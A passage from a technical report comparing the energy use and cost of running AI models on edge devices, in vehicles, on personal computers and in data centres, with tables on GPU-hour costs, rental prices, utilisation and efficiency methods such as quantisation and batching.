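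Newer boards have gained more in speed than in efficiency. In tests reported in *Albireo* (2026), Nvidia's Jetson Thor ran a video detector more than twice as fast as the older Orin but used only 18% less energy for the same clips. Skipping the detector on 19% of the frames cut energy use on the two boards by 14–18% without reducing accuracy.

### Processing video on the spot or in a data centre

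Suppose a detector runs at 30 frames per second on a board that draws 15 watts around the clock:

- energy per frame: 15 watts / 30 frames per second = 0.5 joules
- energy per day: 15 watts × 24 hours = 0.36 kilowatt-hours, for 2.6 million frames

If the board costs $300 and lasts three years, the hardware costs 27 cents a day. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 3.6 cents a day.

The alternative is to send the video to a data centre. In the fruit-detection tests, a desktop GPU handling one image at a time used 0.09 to 0.16 joules per image, not counting the rest of the computer. Taking 0.15 joules and adding 70% for the rest of the site, as at Google, gives about 0.25 joules per frame. The table also assumes three illustrative values: a compressed stream of 4 megabits per second (43 gigabytes a day), 3 watts at the camera to compress and send it, and 0.01 kilowatt-hours of network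 energy per gigabyte.

| Kilowatt-hours per camera per day | On the board | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Compressing and sending | – | 0.07 |
| Network | – | 0.43 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The network figure is the most uncertain, partly because network equipment draws much of its power whether or not it carries traffic, so one extra camera may add less than the average. But even if the data centre used no energy, sending the video would save energy only if the network used less than about 0.007 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. Local processing also looks better with the measured boards, which would need only about 0.18 kilowatt-hours a day at this frame rate.

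The result reverses when the camera has little to process. If it needs only one picture a minute, a board idling at 6 watts uses about 370 joules per picture, unless it can switch off in between. Sending 1,440 pictures of 0.2 megabytes each would take about 0.003 kilowatt-hours of network energy a day, while the idle board would use 0.15.

### Computers in vehicles

Peltonen (2026) argues in *From Smarter to Hungrier* that the most safety-critical functions must always run in the vehicle, because the network may fail. Sending all of a car's data to a data centre would also be impractical. An engineer at the carmaker Lucid describes 14 cameras, each producing 30 frames per second at 5 to 8 million pixels per frame. At three bytes per pixel, that is 6 to 10 gigabytes per second before compression.

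The driverless-taxi company Waymo has designed its own chip for this work. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) calls for "deterministic, low-latency performance", meaning each result must arrive within a predictable time. A server can hold a request until a batch fills up, but a car's computer needs enough spare capacity for the busiest street the car might drive on. The hardware also has to fit in the trunk and run off the car's battery, according to Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026).

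Peltonen measured the power draw of a modest set of driver-assistance equipment in a laboratory: a Jetson AGX Orin computer, a lidar (a laser distance scanner), a stereo camera and two thermal cameras. The equipment drew 85 watts when idle and 108 watts while the computer recorded the sensor data. The computer drew only about 35 watts, less than the lidar. No neural network was running, so a system that also ran one would draw more.

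Driverless taxis need much more power. According to InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?*, early cars from General Motors' Cruise division used 1.5 to 3 kilowatts for self-driving, while Waymo's Jaguar taxis use about 1 kilowatt for a system with 29 cameras and five lidars. Rivian is aiming for 1.1 kilowatts, and the Lucid engineer says the industry is targeting 500 watts. These figures are company statements and analysts' estimates, and they generally include the power used by the sensors.

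Peltonen calculates that an extra 1,000 watts raises an electric car's energy use by about 5%. That holds only at high speed, because a computer uses energy by the hour and not by the kilometre:

extra energy per 100 km = computer power × 100 km / speed

At 100 kilometres per hour, a computer that draws 1 kilowatt adds 1 kilowatt-hour to the 15–20 that an electric car needs for 100 kilometres. In city traffic averaging 25 kilometres per hour, it adds 4 kilowatt-hours over the same distance, or 20–27%. A taxi's computer also draws power while the taxi waits for passengers. Over a 20-hour shift, it uses 20 kilowatt-hours, a third of a 60-kilowatt-hour battery.

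*Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2022) estimates the emissions from computers in a world full of driverless cars by multiplying the number of cars by computer power, hours driven per day and the carbon intensity of electricity. Running an 840-watt computer for an hour a day in each of a billion cars would produce as many emissions as all the world's data centres did in 2018. In a scenario where 95% of vehicles drive themselves, each computer would have to use less than 1.2 kilowatts to keep emissions below that level in 90% of simulations.

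Sudhakar and colleagues calculate that such a car would make 21.6 million inferences per hour if it ran ten networks on each of ten cameras 60 times a second. At 840 watts, that is 0.14 joules per inference, close to what current boards use per frame. The model excludes the sensors, and data centres have grown a great deal since 2018, so the comparison is a better guide to how much energy a future fleet might use than to its share of computing energy.

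### Language models for one user

On a laptop or phone, the energy used to read a language model's weights isn't shared among many users. Adolf calculated the energy per token from measurements Apple published in October 2026 for its Mac Studio desktops. Running Qwen 3.8 27B at 16 bits, the M3 Ultra version produced 12.5 tokens per second at a peak of about 200 watts, and the newer M5 Ultra version produced 19.7 at a peak of about 300 watts. They therefore used at most about 16 and 15 joules per token, respectively. A 500-token answer on the newer machine takes about 25 seconds and uses up to about 2 watt-hours.

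The hardware is not to blame. The model's weights take up 54 gigabytes, so the M5 Ultra's memory bandwidth of 1,200 gigabytes per second allows 22 tokens per second at most. The machine reached almost 90% of that limit, whereas Chen's H100 reached only 27% with a smaller model. The table compares the Mac with servers from earlier sections:

| Machine and model | Requests at once | Joules per token | Equipment counted |
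|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio M5 Ultra, Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 | up to 15 | Whole computer |
| Server with two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, Qwen3.8-27B (Luo and colleagues) | 1 | 30 | Whole server |
| Same server, chat | about 20 | 0.92 | Whole server |
| B200, Qwen 3 32B, chat (Chung and colleagues) | 512 | 0.15 | GPU |

The server needs twice as much energy per token as the Mac when it serves a single user, but only about a sixteenth as much with about 20 requests in progress. Multiplying the B200 figure by Google's factor of 1.7 gives 0.26 joules for the whole site, about a sixtieth of the Mac's figure. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because Apple reported peak power and used a very long context of 65,536 tokens.

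Laptops have less memory bandwidth than these desktops. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip for laptops and small desktops, reads 256 gigabytes per second, which limits a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits to about seven tokens per second. At the chip's power settings of 45 to 120 watts, that is at least 6 to 16 joules per token. Chung and colleagues measured 0.4 joules of GPU energy per token for a model of that size on a shared server, even at 16 bits.

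The time before an answer starts depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic, not on its memory bandwidth. In Apple's comparison of two laptop chips, summarised in Particle.news' *Apple’s MLX Taps M5 Neural Accelerators*, the M5 generated tokens 19–27% faster than the M4, in line with its 28% higher bandwidth, but its faster arithmetic cut the time to the first token by up to a factor of four. Processing the prompt quickly can also save energy. Tom's Hardware found that Nvidia's GB10 generated tokens more slowly than a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip but used less energy for a whole job, because it processed the prompt much faster. Joules per output token are therefore a poor guide to the energy use of jobs with long inputs.

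### When local inference makes sense

A data centre uses less energy than a personal device to run a model of the same size, but people seldom run the same model in both places. At the Mac's rate of about 0.28 joules per gigabyte read, a 4-billion-parameter model that takes up 2.4 gigabytes at 4 bits would need about 0.7 joules per token. A 500-token answer would use 0.09 watt-hours, less than half of Google's median for a Gemini prompt. A phone could use even less. As an illustration, a phone that draws 5 watts while reading 60 gigabytes per second from memory could run a 1.5-gigabyte model at up to 40 tokens per second. At that speed, 500 tokens would use about 0.02 watt-hours, or 0.1% of a 15-watt-hour battery.

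A smaller model saves energy only if it is accurate enough for the task. *Bench360* (Stuhlmann, Fadel Argerich and Fürst, 2025) compared models that fit in 24 gigabytes of GPU memory on tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Larger models quantised to fewer bits often scored higher than smaller ones at 16 bits, but time and energy per token could rise by more than 350%. The worst case was a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which gave the best answers but used disproportionate time and energy. A very small model can be enough for a narrow task. The sign-reading system that Park and colleagues built has 0.72 million parameters in total, and it recognised 95% of the signs filmed by a camera whose footage was not used in training.

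Local inference also has advantages that an energy comparison leaves out. The data stays on the device, there is no network delay, and the model works without a connection. The anonymous dashboard *Apple M5 Max AI Model Benchmarks 2026* (2026) also lists the lack of fees and rate limits. It reports up to 179 tokens per second for a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop chip, which is much faster than people read.

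An owner who pays no fee per token still pays for electricity. At 15 joules each, a million tokens from the 27-billion-parameter model use 4.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs 42 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The M5 Ultra takes 14 hours to generate them. If the owner bought the computer for this purpose, its price is also part of the cost.

Such a machine is best suited to work that can wait. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* describes agents on a Mac Studio that continuously scan the notes for a long review and file new material under the right chapter. At the 200 watts that Apple measured for the M3 Ultra, a Mac Studio generating tokens nonstop would use 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost 48 cents regardless of how many requests the agents made.

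## What does it cost to produce a million tokens?

In late 2026, a large owner that keeps its machines busy can produce a million tokens from a big open model for roughly 5 to 10 cents, counting input and output together. Customers who rent hardware, or leave it idle for much of the day, pay several times as much. The cost depends on the price of an accelerator-hour and how many tokens the accelerator produces in that hour.

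### From the price of a server to an hourly cost

*Rearchitecting the Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, by Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and Microsoft, lists the costs of a data centre full of H100s, based on public prices. It puts power equipment at $7 per watt, cooling equipment at $2.50 per watt, and maintenance, network upkeep and software at $5,800 per server, presumably per year. It gives the price of an eight-GPU server as over $200,000 in one place and $375,000 in another.

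The table below converts these figures into an hourly cost per GPU. It assumes power and cooling equipment sized for the server's maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the network between servers makes up 19% of hardware spending. The cost of capital is an illustrative 10% a year, applied to half the purchase price because the owner recovers the investment gradually.

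| Dollars per H100-hour | $200,000 server | $375,000 server |
|---|---|---|
| Server, over 5 years | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Network between servers, over 7 years | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Power and cooling equipment, over 15 years | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Maintenance, network upkeep and software | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Electricity | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cost of capital | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 1.17 | 1.91 |

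The table omits the building's shell, one of the smallest items in the paper's breakdown. It includes staff costs only for maintenance and monitoring, so the engineers who run the serving software would be an additional cost.

SemiAnalysis' July 2026 estimates, given in *GLM 5/5.1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar*, are that the largest cloud companies pay $1.17 an hour to own and run an H100, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.31 for a GB300. The exact match with the cheaper column is partly luck, since the figures would not have matched with a different interest rate. But it suggests that big buyers pay far less than $375,000 for a server, and that the server accounts for about half the hourly cost.

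*An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) notes that networking, cooling and power equipment often costs as much to buy as the chips. In the cheaper column, this equipment comes to about $18,000 per GPU, against $25,000 for the GPU's share of the server. Its share of the hourly cost is smaller because it lasts longer.

Stojkovic and colleagues also find that servers dominate the annual cost of a whole site, with energy second at a much smaller share. Their example is a 10-megawatt data centre with about 500 H100 servers. Nexithon Technologies' *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (2026), a summary of the study, puts IT equipment at 60–70% of the annual cost. The study's own unit prices suggest an even larger share. At $375,000 each, 500 servers cost $37.5 million a year over five years, while the site's 70 gigawatt-hours of electricity cost only $1.4–2.8 million at the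 assumed 2 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 70 gigawatt-hours look too high, since 500 servers running at maximum power all year would use 45, and a lower figure would reduce electricity's share further.

### What renters pay

Anyone who rents a GPU pays much more than a large owner does. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals from neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. Amazon charged $5.97 for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $3.68 for the B200.

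The H100 and B200 rents are a little over twice the large owner's cost. Part of the difference is profit. Smaller companies also pay more for hardware and loans, and the rent has to cover hours when nobody rents the machine.

Advertised GPU rental prices are an imperfect guide to the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, explains that most rentals by value are under private contracts of at least several months. Providers seldom change the posted hourly price. When demand rises, they run out of machines before they charge more.

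### The electricity share

Oviedo and colleagues assumed that an H100 server draws 7.14 kilowatts in steady use, or about 0.9 kilowatts per GPU. At a PUE of 1.2 and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

0.9 kilowatts × 1.2 × $0.08 = $0.086 per hour

This electricity cost is 7% of a large owner's $1.17 and 3% of the $2.74 rent, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the owner's cost per token by only 7%. The share is similar for newer chips. A GB300 accounts for about 1.6 of the 12.7 kilowatts used by the server that Wickham described, which costs 15 cents an hour at full load, or 7% of $2.31.

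Power adds more to the cost than the electricity bill alone, because an owner also has to build power and cooling equipment for every watt. In the cheaper column of the table, that equipment adds 9 cents an hour, and the capital tied up in it adds another 7. Together with electricity, this comes to about a fifth of the total.

The price of a token is therefore a poor guide to the energy used to produce it. A dollar buys 0.85 hours of an H100 at the large owner's cost, and the chip and its share of the site use about 0.9 kilowatt-hours in that time. At Amazon's rate, a dollar buys 10 minutes, in which they use 0.18 kilowatt-hours. Two providers could charge the same price while using very different amounts of electricity. On a single operator's machines, cost and energy are more closely linked because both depend on how long a request occupies the hardware.

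### How InferenceX estimates the cost per token

InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, measures the second half of the calculation, the number of tokens per hour. It runs open models on chips from Nvidia, AMD and others, and raises the number of simultaneous requests step by step. Tom's Hardware describes the result as a curve of throughput against interactivity, with cost estimates for both owners and renters. SemiAnalysis calculates the cost per token by dividing a chip's hourly cost by its throughput, interpolating between measured points.

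One set of tests uses fixed lengths, such as "8K/1K", which means about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The other, AgentX, replays recorded coding sessions. SemiAnalysis explains in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* that the fixed-length tests are better for comparing chips and low-level software, while AgentX results also depend on how well a system stores and moves KV caches.

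The estimates have several gaps:

- The tests run under constant load. SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership* says that such models can include expected utilisation in the hourly cost, but unless this one does, quiet hours come on top.
- The cost of training the model is missing, as are the provider's research, sales and customer support.
- Some systems run prefill and decode on separate chips. For these, InferenceX divides by the number of prefill or decode chips instead of the total, so SemiAnalysis warns against comparing them directly with other systems.

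The table gives costs for large open models in the 8K/1K test, at the large owner's rates. The figures for 100 and 200 tokens per second come from the SemiAnalysis pages *Agentic inference costs* and *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. The last column divides the whole cost by the number of output tokens, so the cost per million output tokens includes the cost of processing the eight million input tokens that go with them.

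| Model and chip | Tokens per second per user | Dollars per million tokens, input and output | Dollars per million output tokens, input included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 (744 billion parameters), GB200 | 36 | 0.049 | 0.44 |
| GLM 5.1, GB200 | 50 | 0.052 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion), B200 | 100 | 0.044 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5, B200 | 200 | 0.106 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion), B300 | 200 | 1.41 | 12.7 |

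The Qwen3.5 figure at 200 tokens per second is derived from the B300's cost of $0.119, which SemiAnalysis says is 12% higher than the B200's. The two Qwen3.5 figures may also come from different dates, which matters because the cost at 100 tokens per second had fallen by 38% since mid-September.

SemiAnalysis does not split these costs between input and output, but the two Qwen3.5 results put limits on the split. With eight input tokens for each output token:

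9 × cost per token overall = 8 × cost per input token + cost per output token

At 100 tokens per second, the left side is $0.40 per million, so input costs at most $0.05 per million tokens. If prefill costs the same at 200 tokens per second, the whole increase from $0.40 to $0.95 comes from decode, and a million output tokens at that speed cost between $0.56 and $0.95.

Counting input and output tokens together can also make expensive work look cheap. On AgentX, Qwen3.5 costs $0.007 per million tokens on a B200 at 100 tokens per second, a sixth of its cost in the 8K/1K test. But the median AgentX request has 320 input tokens, most of them cached, for each output token, so the cost is about $2.25 per million output tokens, more than five times the cost per output token in the 8K/1K test. One such request costs about a tenth of a cent.

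### What idle time does to the cost

The owner or renter of a GPU pays for every hour, whether or not customers send requests. Baranwal (2026), in *Token Economics Across Traffic Profiles on Dedicated GPUs*, worked out the effect for a customer of the cloud company DigitalOcean. The customer rents one H200 for $3.44 an hour to run Llama 3.3 70B at 8 bits. With 1,024 input and 1,024 output tokens per request, the GPU produced up to 2,036 output tokens per second. Baranwal then assumed three patterns of traffic:

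- A steady service runs at 88% of capacity for twelve hours and 58% for the other twelve, an average of 73%.
- A business application runs at 80% for eight hours, 30% for eight and 10% overnight, an average of 40%.
- A service that sends only some of its requests to this model runs at a constant 25%.

The cost per million output tokens is $3.44 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 2,036 × utilisation). This is $0.47 at full load, $0.64 for the steady service, $1.17 for the business application, $1.88 at 25% utilisation and $4.69 during the business application's nights.

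These percentages are shares of the GPU's maximum output, and standard monitoring tools don't report them. Nvidia's tool shows the percentage of time the GPU is running any program. Baranwal warns that it can read 90% or more while the GPU produces a small fraction of the tokens it could. Baranwal cites figures for real fleets ranging from under 5% in poorly managed ones to 60–70% in well-tuned ones.

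The cost also depends on how many requests the GPU handles at once while it is busy. In Baranwal's tests, a million output tokens cost $20.32 with one request at a time, $2.73 with 8 and $0.45 with 128. Going from 128 to 256 saved nothing more and increased the average wait for the first token from 4.4 seconds to 16.

### Renting a GPU or paying per token

Instead of renting a GPU, a customer can pay per token and let the provider deal with idle time. DigitalOcean charges $0.65 per million tokens for the same model. Renting a GPU for a full month costs $3.44 × 730 hours, or $2,511, which would buy 3.86 billion tokens at that price. A customer who needs more tokens than that each month saves money by renting.

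Baranwal concludes that the GPU has to run at 72% of capacity to reach this point. That seems to be a mistake, because the calculation compares a cost per output token with a price that applies to input tokens as well. In the test, the GPU handled 4,072 tokens per second when both are counted, so break-even is at half the utilisation, about 36%:

| Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens | Cost per million tokens, input and output | Compared with $0.65 |
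|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.47 | $0.23 | 64% cheaper |
| 73% (steady) | $0.64 | $0.32 | 51% cheaper |
| 40% (business hours) | $1.17 | $0.59 | 10% cheaper |
| 25% (partial traffic) | $1.88 | $0.94 | 44% more expensive |
| 10% (overnight) | $4.69 | $2.35 | 3.6 times as expensive |

For the business application, Baranwal calculates that renting a GPU would cost 80% more than paying per token. With the correction, renting would cost about 10% less. Switching to per-token pricing at night could save more, but only if the GPU rental stopped during those hours.

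The break-even point also depends on the hardware. A single H100 rents for almost the same price, $3.39, but has little memory left for KV caches after loading the weights. It produced at most 335 output tokens per second, which makes renting more expensive than paying per token even at full load. Even with suitable hardware, a small provider is at a disadvantage to one with many customers, which can keep its machines fuller because those customers' busy hours fall at different times.

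### DeepSeek's figures for one day in 2025

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a rare look at the costs of a real service by publishing statistics for its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours on February 27 and 28. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the statistics. The service processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of about 227 nodes, each with eight H800 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the day cost $87,072.

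We can use the throughput per node to estimate the costs of input and output tokens separately. A node costs $16 an hour at that rent. It processed 73,700 input tokens per second during prefill, including cached ones, and generated 14,800 output tokens per second during decode.

- input: $16 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 73,700) = $0.06 per million tokens
- output: $16 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 14,800) = $0.30 per million tokens

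These costs, multiplied by the day's token counts, add up to almost exactly $87,072. An output token therefore cost five times as much as an average input token, with each user receiving 20 to 22 tokens per second.

An outside team later got comparable results with open software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node on H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 8 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens. The inputs were only 2,000 tokens long, while DeepSeek's average context was about 5,000, which probably explains part of the lower output cost.

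DeepSeek also calculated what it would have earned if every customer had paid R1's prices. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists those prices as $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. Revenue would have been $562,027, which is 545% more than the cost and gives a gross margin of 85%.

Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reported that actual revenue was "substantially lower". The website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The cost figure equals the number of GPUs times $2 an hour for 24 hours, so it includes nothing for training, research or other staff. It also covers only the nodes in use at each moment. Paying for the peak of 278 nodes all day would have raised the cost by 23%.

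### How long do chips keep their value?

The largest item in an accelerator's hourly cost depends on a guess about how long the hardware will be worth using. If the $200,000 server had a useful life of three years instead of five, the total would rise from $1.17 to about $1.55 per GPU-hour. With a six-year life, the total would fall to $1.08. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that large cloud companies use six years in their accounts.

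The investor Michael Burry argues that these companies overstate their profits by assuming that their hardware will last too long. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that the largest of them will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

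The chips seldom wear out within six years. Zeoli cites records from an American research cluster with over a thousand A100s and H100s, where operators replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% comes from a count of interruptions during a training run at Meta, most of which a restart fixes. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, about ten years after Nvidia launched the chip.

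Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s shipped six years earlier were running at full utilisation, as quoted in Blockworks' *Friday charts*. A Google executive said the same of seven- and eight-year-old TPUs in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*. Both companies benefit from saying so, and high utilisation doesn't settle the dispute. Electricity and upkeep for an H100 cost about 17 cents an hour, by the table above, and an owner who has already bought the chip will keep it running at any rent above that, even if it has lost most of its value. Rajgopal also argues that old chips still working doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays.

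Rents are better evidence, and so far they count against Burry's warning. SemiAnalysis' price history shows one-year H100 contracts at $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 and $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. An owner who bought an H100 in early 2023 and wrote it off over three years would have valued it at nothing by April 2026, when it still rented for about four-fifths of its 2023 rate. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) draws the same conclusion from rents for older chips.

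But the recovery came from a shortage. SemiAnalysis attributes it to rising demand, especially from AI agents, and to expensive memory, which pushed up server prices and delayed new data centres. If supply catches up, rents for old chips could fall quickly. Some fell even during the shortage. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted price for the oldest group of GPUs dropped from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The mix of chips and providers behind each median changed over that time, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

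The best lifetime may differ from chip to chip. Stojkovic and colleagues simulated thousands of replacement policies and found that replacing V100s as soon as A100s arrived saved money. For most other generations before the B100, keeping the old chips for more than six years was cheaper. The best lifetime also depends on the size of the models being served. Per watt and per dollar, an A100 served 8–23% more requests within the time limits than an H100 on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but only about half as many on a 70-billion-parameter model. An owner who runs small models can therefore justify keeping the same chip longer than one who serves only the largest models.

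## How far do model design and serving software cut the cost?

On unchanged hardware, better models and serving software could plausibly cut the energy used per answer five- to tenfold, compared with a 2025 service that already used batching. This range is based on estimates by Microsoft researchers, and nobody has measured the combined effect. The evidence for individual methods is better, but most help only under certain conditions, and a method that halves the cost of serving one user can raise the cost of serving a hundred at once.

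### Smaller models and distillation

A smaller model needs fewer weight reads, less arithmetic and usually less cache memory for each token. Distillation can make a small model more capable. The developer has a large "teacher" model produce answers, or its probabilities for each next token, and trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce them. Customers then use only the student. Google makes its Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models this way. Elsworth and colleagues note that a smaller model can also run in larger batches and still answer within the same time limit.

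Oviedo and colleagues estimate, based on published results, that distillation cuts energy use by a factor of 5 to 10. They also cite models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that performed about as well as models three to five times larger.

Small models tend to do worse on factual knowledge. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, with V4-Flash, which has 13 billion. Flash scored lower on knowledge tests and matched Pro on reasoning tasks only with a larger budget of thinking tokens. Each Flash token takes about a quarter of the arithmetic of a Pro token, so Flash would lose that advantage if it needed about four times as many tokens.

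Better training data can also make a smaller model good enough. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model's base version matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. It still trails the largest models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model reduces the arithmetic for each token by running only a few of its experts. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen 3 models of similar total size on B200 GPUs. The version with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense version with 32 billion.

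The number of active parameters differs by a factor of about ten, so energy fell much less than the amount of arithmetic did. A likely reason is that the GPU still has to read nearly all the weights for a large batch. The design also doesn't reduce cache reads.

All the parameters also have to fit in memory. Qwen 3 235B has only 22 billion active parameters, but it used more energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter model because it had to run on more GPUs. Qwen 3 235B would still use far less than a dense model with 235 billion parameters.

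Adding users slows a mixture-of-experts model more than a dense one, because each new request activates more experts. In *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured the time between successive tokens for each user on H100 and H200 GPUs. Going from 1 to 32 simultaneous requests increased this time by 9–34% on dense models, but multiplied it by 2.5 to 4 on mixture-of-experts models.

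Operators can reduce this problem by spreading the experts over more GPUs, a technique called wide expert parallelism. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains it with DeepSeek R1, which has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 reduces the number of experts each GPU holds per layer from 32 to 4, which leaves more memory for KV caches. Each expert also receives tokens from eight times as many GPUs, so every read of its weights serves more users.

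The GPUs must exchange tokens at every expert layer, which requires a fast network. The technique also needs a large batch. With four requests, at most 32 of the 256 experts are used, so some GPUs may sit idle. In that case, splitting every expert across all the GPUs works better.

### Attention designs with a smaller KV cache

A smaller KV cache lets more users fit in memory and reduces the data that each decode step has to read. Earlier designs let several attention heads share keys and values, or limited some layers to the most recent tokens. DeepSeek's 2026 models go further in four ways:

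- They merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry.
- In some layers, a quick scoring step picks the most relevant entries, and the model reads only those.
- In V4.1-Flash, several layers share one cache instead of each keeping its own.
- V4.1-Flash stores most of the cache in 4-bit numbers.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. V4.1-Flash caches 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash and 1/437 as much as DeepSeek's first model. Llama 3.1 70B caches about 330,000 bytes per token. For a context of 128,000 tokens, that comes to 42 gigabytes per user for Llama and 0.11 gigabytes for V4.1-Flash, which also keeps a small fixed-size cache for the latest tokens.

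V4.1-Flash also reduces the computation needed for prefill. Its upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the lower 20, so most input tokens can skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion active parameters per token during prefill and 16 billion during decode. This suits coding agents, which process far more input than they generate.

A developer has to choose such a design before training, so an operator cannot add it to an existing model. It also saves little when contexts are short, because the weights then account for most of the memory reads. Compression discards information, although DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of quality from the 4-bit cache.

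### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the bytes of weights the chip has to read and lets it use faster arithmetic circuits. In the usual 8-bit method, the software converts the weights once, in advance, but during inference it has to convert the intermediate results at each layer and scale the outputs back.

Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models at equal batch sizes:

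| Requests in the batch | 8-bit used less energy | Change in energy per token | Median change | 8-bit was faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +13% to +56% | +30% | 1 of 7 |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | −12% to +32% | +1% | 11 of 13 |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −29% to 0% | −11% | 11 of 12 |

They attribute the losses in small batches to the extra conversion work and to arithmetic units that are mostly idle, so making them faster doesn't help. Halving the weight reads should help most in small batches, where those reads dominate, so the losses probably reflect immature software more than a physical limit. One model, Qwen 3 Coder 480B, did worse with 8 bits at every batch size. For this model, the serving software could only divide the attention work by request, not split each request evenly across GPUs, so GPUs with short requests had to wait for those with long ones.

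A median saving of 11% looks small next to the 1.4- to 2.4-fold increase in throughput that Oviedo and colleagues cite for 8-bit numbers on H100s. This may be partly because the comparison at equal batch sizes leaves out the memory that quantisation frees. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 of a B200's 180 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 15 users with 8,000 tokens of context each. At 8 bits, the weights take up 70 gigabytes and about 42 users fit.

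Using fewer bits can also make answers worse, and easy tests may not show it. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They warn that models now do so well on this test that users could notice a loss of quality that it misses. DeepSeek trained V4 with its expert weights rounded to 4 bits so the model could adapt to the rounding. On current chips, multiplying these weights by 8-bit numbers is no faster than 8-bit arithmetic, so the benefit comes from using less memory.

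### Keeping the batch full

Early serving software filled a batch, ran it until the longest answer finished and then started the next one. Suppose four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The batch runs for 1,000 steps and has room for 4,000 tokens, but it produces only 1,600. With continuous batching, the server checks for completed answers after every step and gives their places to the next requests in the queue.

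Paged memory reduces the cache space wasted on each request. An answer's length isn't known in advance, so older systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer allowed. If they reserved space for 8,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B and the request used 2,000, three-quarters of the 2.6 gigabytes stayed empty. The serving program vLLM, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the text grows. In this example, nearly four times as many requests would fit in the same memory.

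Both methods matter because full batches use much less GPU energy per token. In tests by Ma and colleagues with short prompts and 512-token outputs, raising the batch size from one request to 64 cut GPU energy per token by a factor of 24 to 41 on five dense models and by a factor of 8 to 13 on four mixture-of-experts models. Neither method helps a service that has too few requests to fill a batch, and paging can't make room for more requests when their contexts really are long.

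### Reusing cached prefixes

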